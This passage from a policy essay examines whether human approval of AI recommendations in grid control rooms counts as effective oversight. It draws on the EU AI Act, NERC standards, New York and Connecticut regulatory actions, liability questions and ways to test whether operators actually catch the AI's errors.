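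The operator with 250 quick approvals could therefore be using a tool that satisfies every point in paragraph 4. The provider can supply clear documentation, a bias warning, a reject button and a stop function, and the operator can ignore them all. The Act requires high-risk systems to log events and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months, so the approval times may well be on record. But Article 14 doesn't require anyone to calculate them or set a limit for them.

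An authority that examined the log could argue that the approvals were not effective oversight. It could also cite Article 26, which requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The company could reply that its operator had all three and was free to refuse. Until a court or further guidance settles the question, the approvals would probably be accepted as oversight unless something went wrong.

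### NERC's binding standards

NERC's standards regulate the people and companies that run the grid and largely leave the choice of technology to them. Grid companies in the United States must follow the standards, and penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

NERC's TOP-001 standard requires a company that operates a transmission grid to keep it reliable, through its own actions or by issuing operating instructions to others. Recipients must comply unless doing so is physically impossible or would breach safety, equipment or legal requirements. NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel, so an AI recommendation is not binding until an operator turns it into a command. Under PER-003, companies must staff real-time operating positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. Operators must pass an exam to earn the certificate and complete continuing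 education to keep it.

Other standards concern the operator's skills and information. PER-005 requires companies to base training on the tasks their operators perform and to verify at least once that each operator can do them. TOP-010 requires procedures for the quality of real-time data and analysis, and a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm processor fails, a safeguard FirstEnergy lacked in 2003.

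These standards do not set separate rules for AI. HSI's *AI in the Control Room*, a blog post from a training vendor, says that NERC did not write its cybersecurity standards with self-learning or frequently updated systems in mind. Companies have to decide for themselves who approves a model and how to track its updates. NERC's 2026 alert on computational load covers AI data centers as customers, not AI in the control room.

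An auditor applying these standards would probably accept the 250 approvals because the operator is certified, has the authority to refuse and issues every command personally. If the 251st recommendation is wrong and overloads an important line for too long, the company may violate an operating limit, but not a duty to review the AI's advice, because the standards contain no such specific duty. PER-005 also requires a minimum of one verification, which could miss a habit that the operator develops later.

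### NERC's white paper

In November 2024, NERC addressed AI in control rooms more directly in a non-binding white paper. According to the American Public Power Association, NERC did not debate in the paper whether companies should use AI in real-time operations, because its anonymized survey and interviews showed that some already do. The decision-makers who took part described various uses, and attitudes in the industry range from actively avoiding AI to embracing it. A survey of this kind cannot establish whether operators catch AI's mistakes.

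The white paper recommends that operators have the final input on AI-generated actions and be able to question the accuracy of an AI's responses. It attributes many early failures of new technology to poor interaction between people and systems, and rejects the idea that people are hazards that designers should remove from the process.

Its most practical recommendation is that companies let operators use the attention AI saves to monitor the grid, instead of giving them more distractions and making them switch between tasks more often. An operator who has to answer a pop-up while talking to a power station and watching a storm is likely to approve it quickly.

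The operator made the last decision in all 250 approvals, which meets the white paper's principle of final input but not its principle of questioning the system. A company that adopts only the principle of final input could therefore treat rubber-stamping as good practice.

### New York's order and Connecticut's petition

NERC oversees the bulk power system. Its comments to the US Department of Energy cite the legal definition of that system, which includes transmission facilities, their control systems and the generation needed to keep transmission reliable, but excludes local distribution. State regulators are therefore mainly responsible for overseeing an AI that controls the voltage on a local distribution line.

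On September 17, 2026, the New York State Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their use of AI twice a year. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that the inquiry covers gas, water and electric utilities. According to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, the inquiry will examine how utilities use AI and which types, such as machine learning or generative AI. Utilities increasingly use AI to inspect facilities, model outages and serve customers.

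The commission's chairman, Rory Christian, acknowledged that some uses of AI may bring net benefits. Dennis DiBari of the state's Department of Public Service called the possible failure or misconfiguration of AI in critical infrastructure a new category of risk. The commission plans to use the reports to decide what future regulation is needed.

The first reports are due within 60 days, or around mid-November. National Grid has said it will provide "the inventory requested". The New York Independent System Operator, which runs the state's transmission grid, is separate from the utilities and federally regulated, so an inventory of the utilities' tools may leave out those in the operator's control room.

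From an inventory, the commission could learn that a utility uses an overload tool, that the tool relies on machine learning and that an operator approves its recommendations. The commission would learn about the 5-second approvals only if the inventory also included approval times. A reporting requirement alone would not prohibit those approvals or establish that they are adequate oversight.

The order still has two advantages over the AI Act. It is reportedly not limited to safety components, so it could cover the recommendation tools that the Commission's draft mostly leaves out, and its first reports are due more than a year before the Act's high-risk requirements apply.

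Connecticut regulators may ask utilities more directly about human oversight. In October 2026, Attorney General William Tong and Consumer Counsel Claire Coleman petitioned the state's Public Utilities Regulatory Authority to review the use of AI in electric, gas and water systems. *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use* (Keller, 2026) reports that they cited statements by Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools. WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* lists the information they want, including details of each system, its level of human oversight, the protocols for its use and its vendors.

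The petition is a request, so it does not create a new duty for utilities. If the authority grants it, much will depend on what "level of human oversight" means. A utility could accurately describe the 250 approvals as "human in the loop", but the authority would learn more by asking how many recommendations operators reject, how long operators take to review them and whether they have ever caught a wrong one.

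### Who is responsible for an approved recommendation

Suppose the AI's 251st recommendation is wrong, the operator approves it and a town loses power. Under NERC's standards, the grid company is responsible for any violation and cannot pass that responsibility to its software vendor. For a high-risk system under the AI Act, the provider is responsible for the design and instructions, and the grid company must follow those instructions and assign competent people to oversee it. The operator's approval does not cancel either company's duties. Fines under the Act for breaching them can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Whether residents receive compensation depends instead on contracts and liability law.

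In practice, people may still blame the operator, whose name is on the command. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over.

Workload is one way to distinguish such a case from ordinary carelessness. If an AI sends 20 recommendations an hour and each takes 4 minutes to check, an operator who did nothing else could check 15 and would have to approve or reject the other five without a full check. If one of those five causes the outage, the main error is the company's decision to give one person so many recommendations. An operator who receives four recommendations in a quiet shift and approves them all unread has a much weaker excuse.

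Investigators can make this distinction only if the log records, along with the approval, how much time remained before the line reached its limit, what other alarms were active and which displays the operator had opened.

### Flexible rules or measurable ones

Oversight rules should be flexible for good reasons. The AI Act applies to hospitals, employers and power grids, and even a critical forum post, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, accepts that a law covering so many fields has to leave room for interpretation. Approval within 5 seconds can also be reasonable, because the operator may have diagnosed the overload before the advice appeared, or studied the same switching plan a month earlier, as TenneT's operators can with their shortlist.

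A fixed minimum review time would be easy to enforce, but operators could meet it just by waiting. If the minimum were one minute, the operator in the example would spend almost 4 more hours on the 250 approvals without necessarily checking anything. The rule could also delay an urgent action that the operator had already verified.

However, a flexible rule makes poor oversight hard to prove. A company can show an inspector the reject button, but the inspector has no agreed standard for showing that nobody really uses it. The forum post argues that more accurate systems are harder to supervise because people who trust them detect fewer failures. It goes too far in saying that Article 14 neither acknowledges nor addresses such problems, since the article names automation bias, but being aware of a bias doesn't solve it. An interviewee in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*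 similarly warns that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) examines how authorities could test compliance with Article 14. A checklist takes little work, but oversight that does not work can still pass it. An experiment with operators is more informative but takes more work, and its results may not apply to another control room. For a grid tool, authorities might use a checklist to check whether there is a stop button, or an experiment to measure how often operators stop the tool when it is wrong.

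A regulator could require the experiment without prescribing a review time. Suppose a company inserts 20 wrong recommendations into simulator sessions and an operator rejects 18. The catch rate is 90 percent, but with so few cases the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 68 to 99 percent. If five similar operators together reject 90 of 100, the interval narrows to about 82 to 95 percent. The company would also have to count how many correct recommendations the operators reject, since an operator who rejected everything would have a perfect catch rate.

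The rule could require companies to report these results and correct poor ones, but let them choose the interface, training and staffing. The operator with 250 approvals might do well, which would suggest that the speed comes from expertise. But people tend to be more careful when they know someone is testing them, so the company should also compare simulator behavior with the control-room log. If the operator takes 4 minutes per recommendation in the simulator and 5 seconds on shift, the simulator result is weak evidence of how the operator reviews recommendations on shift.
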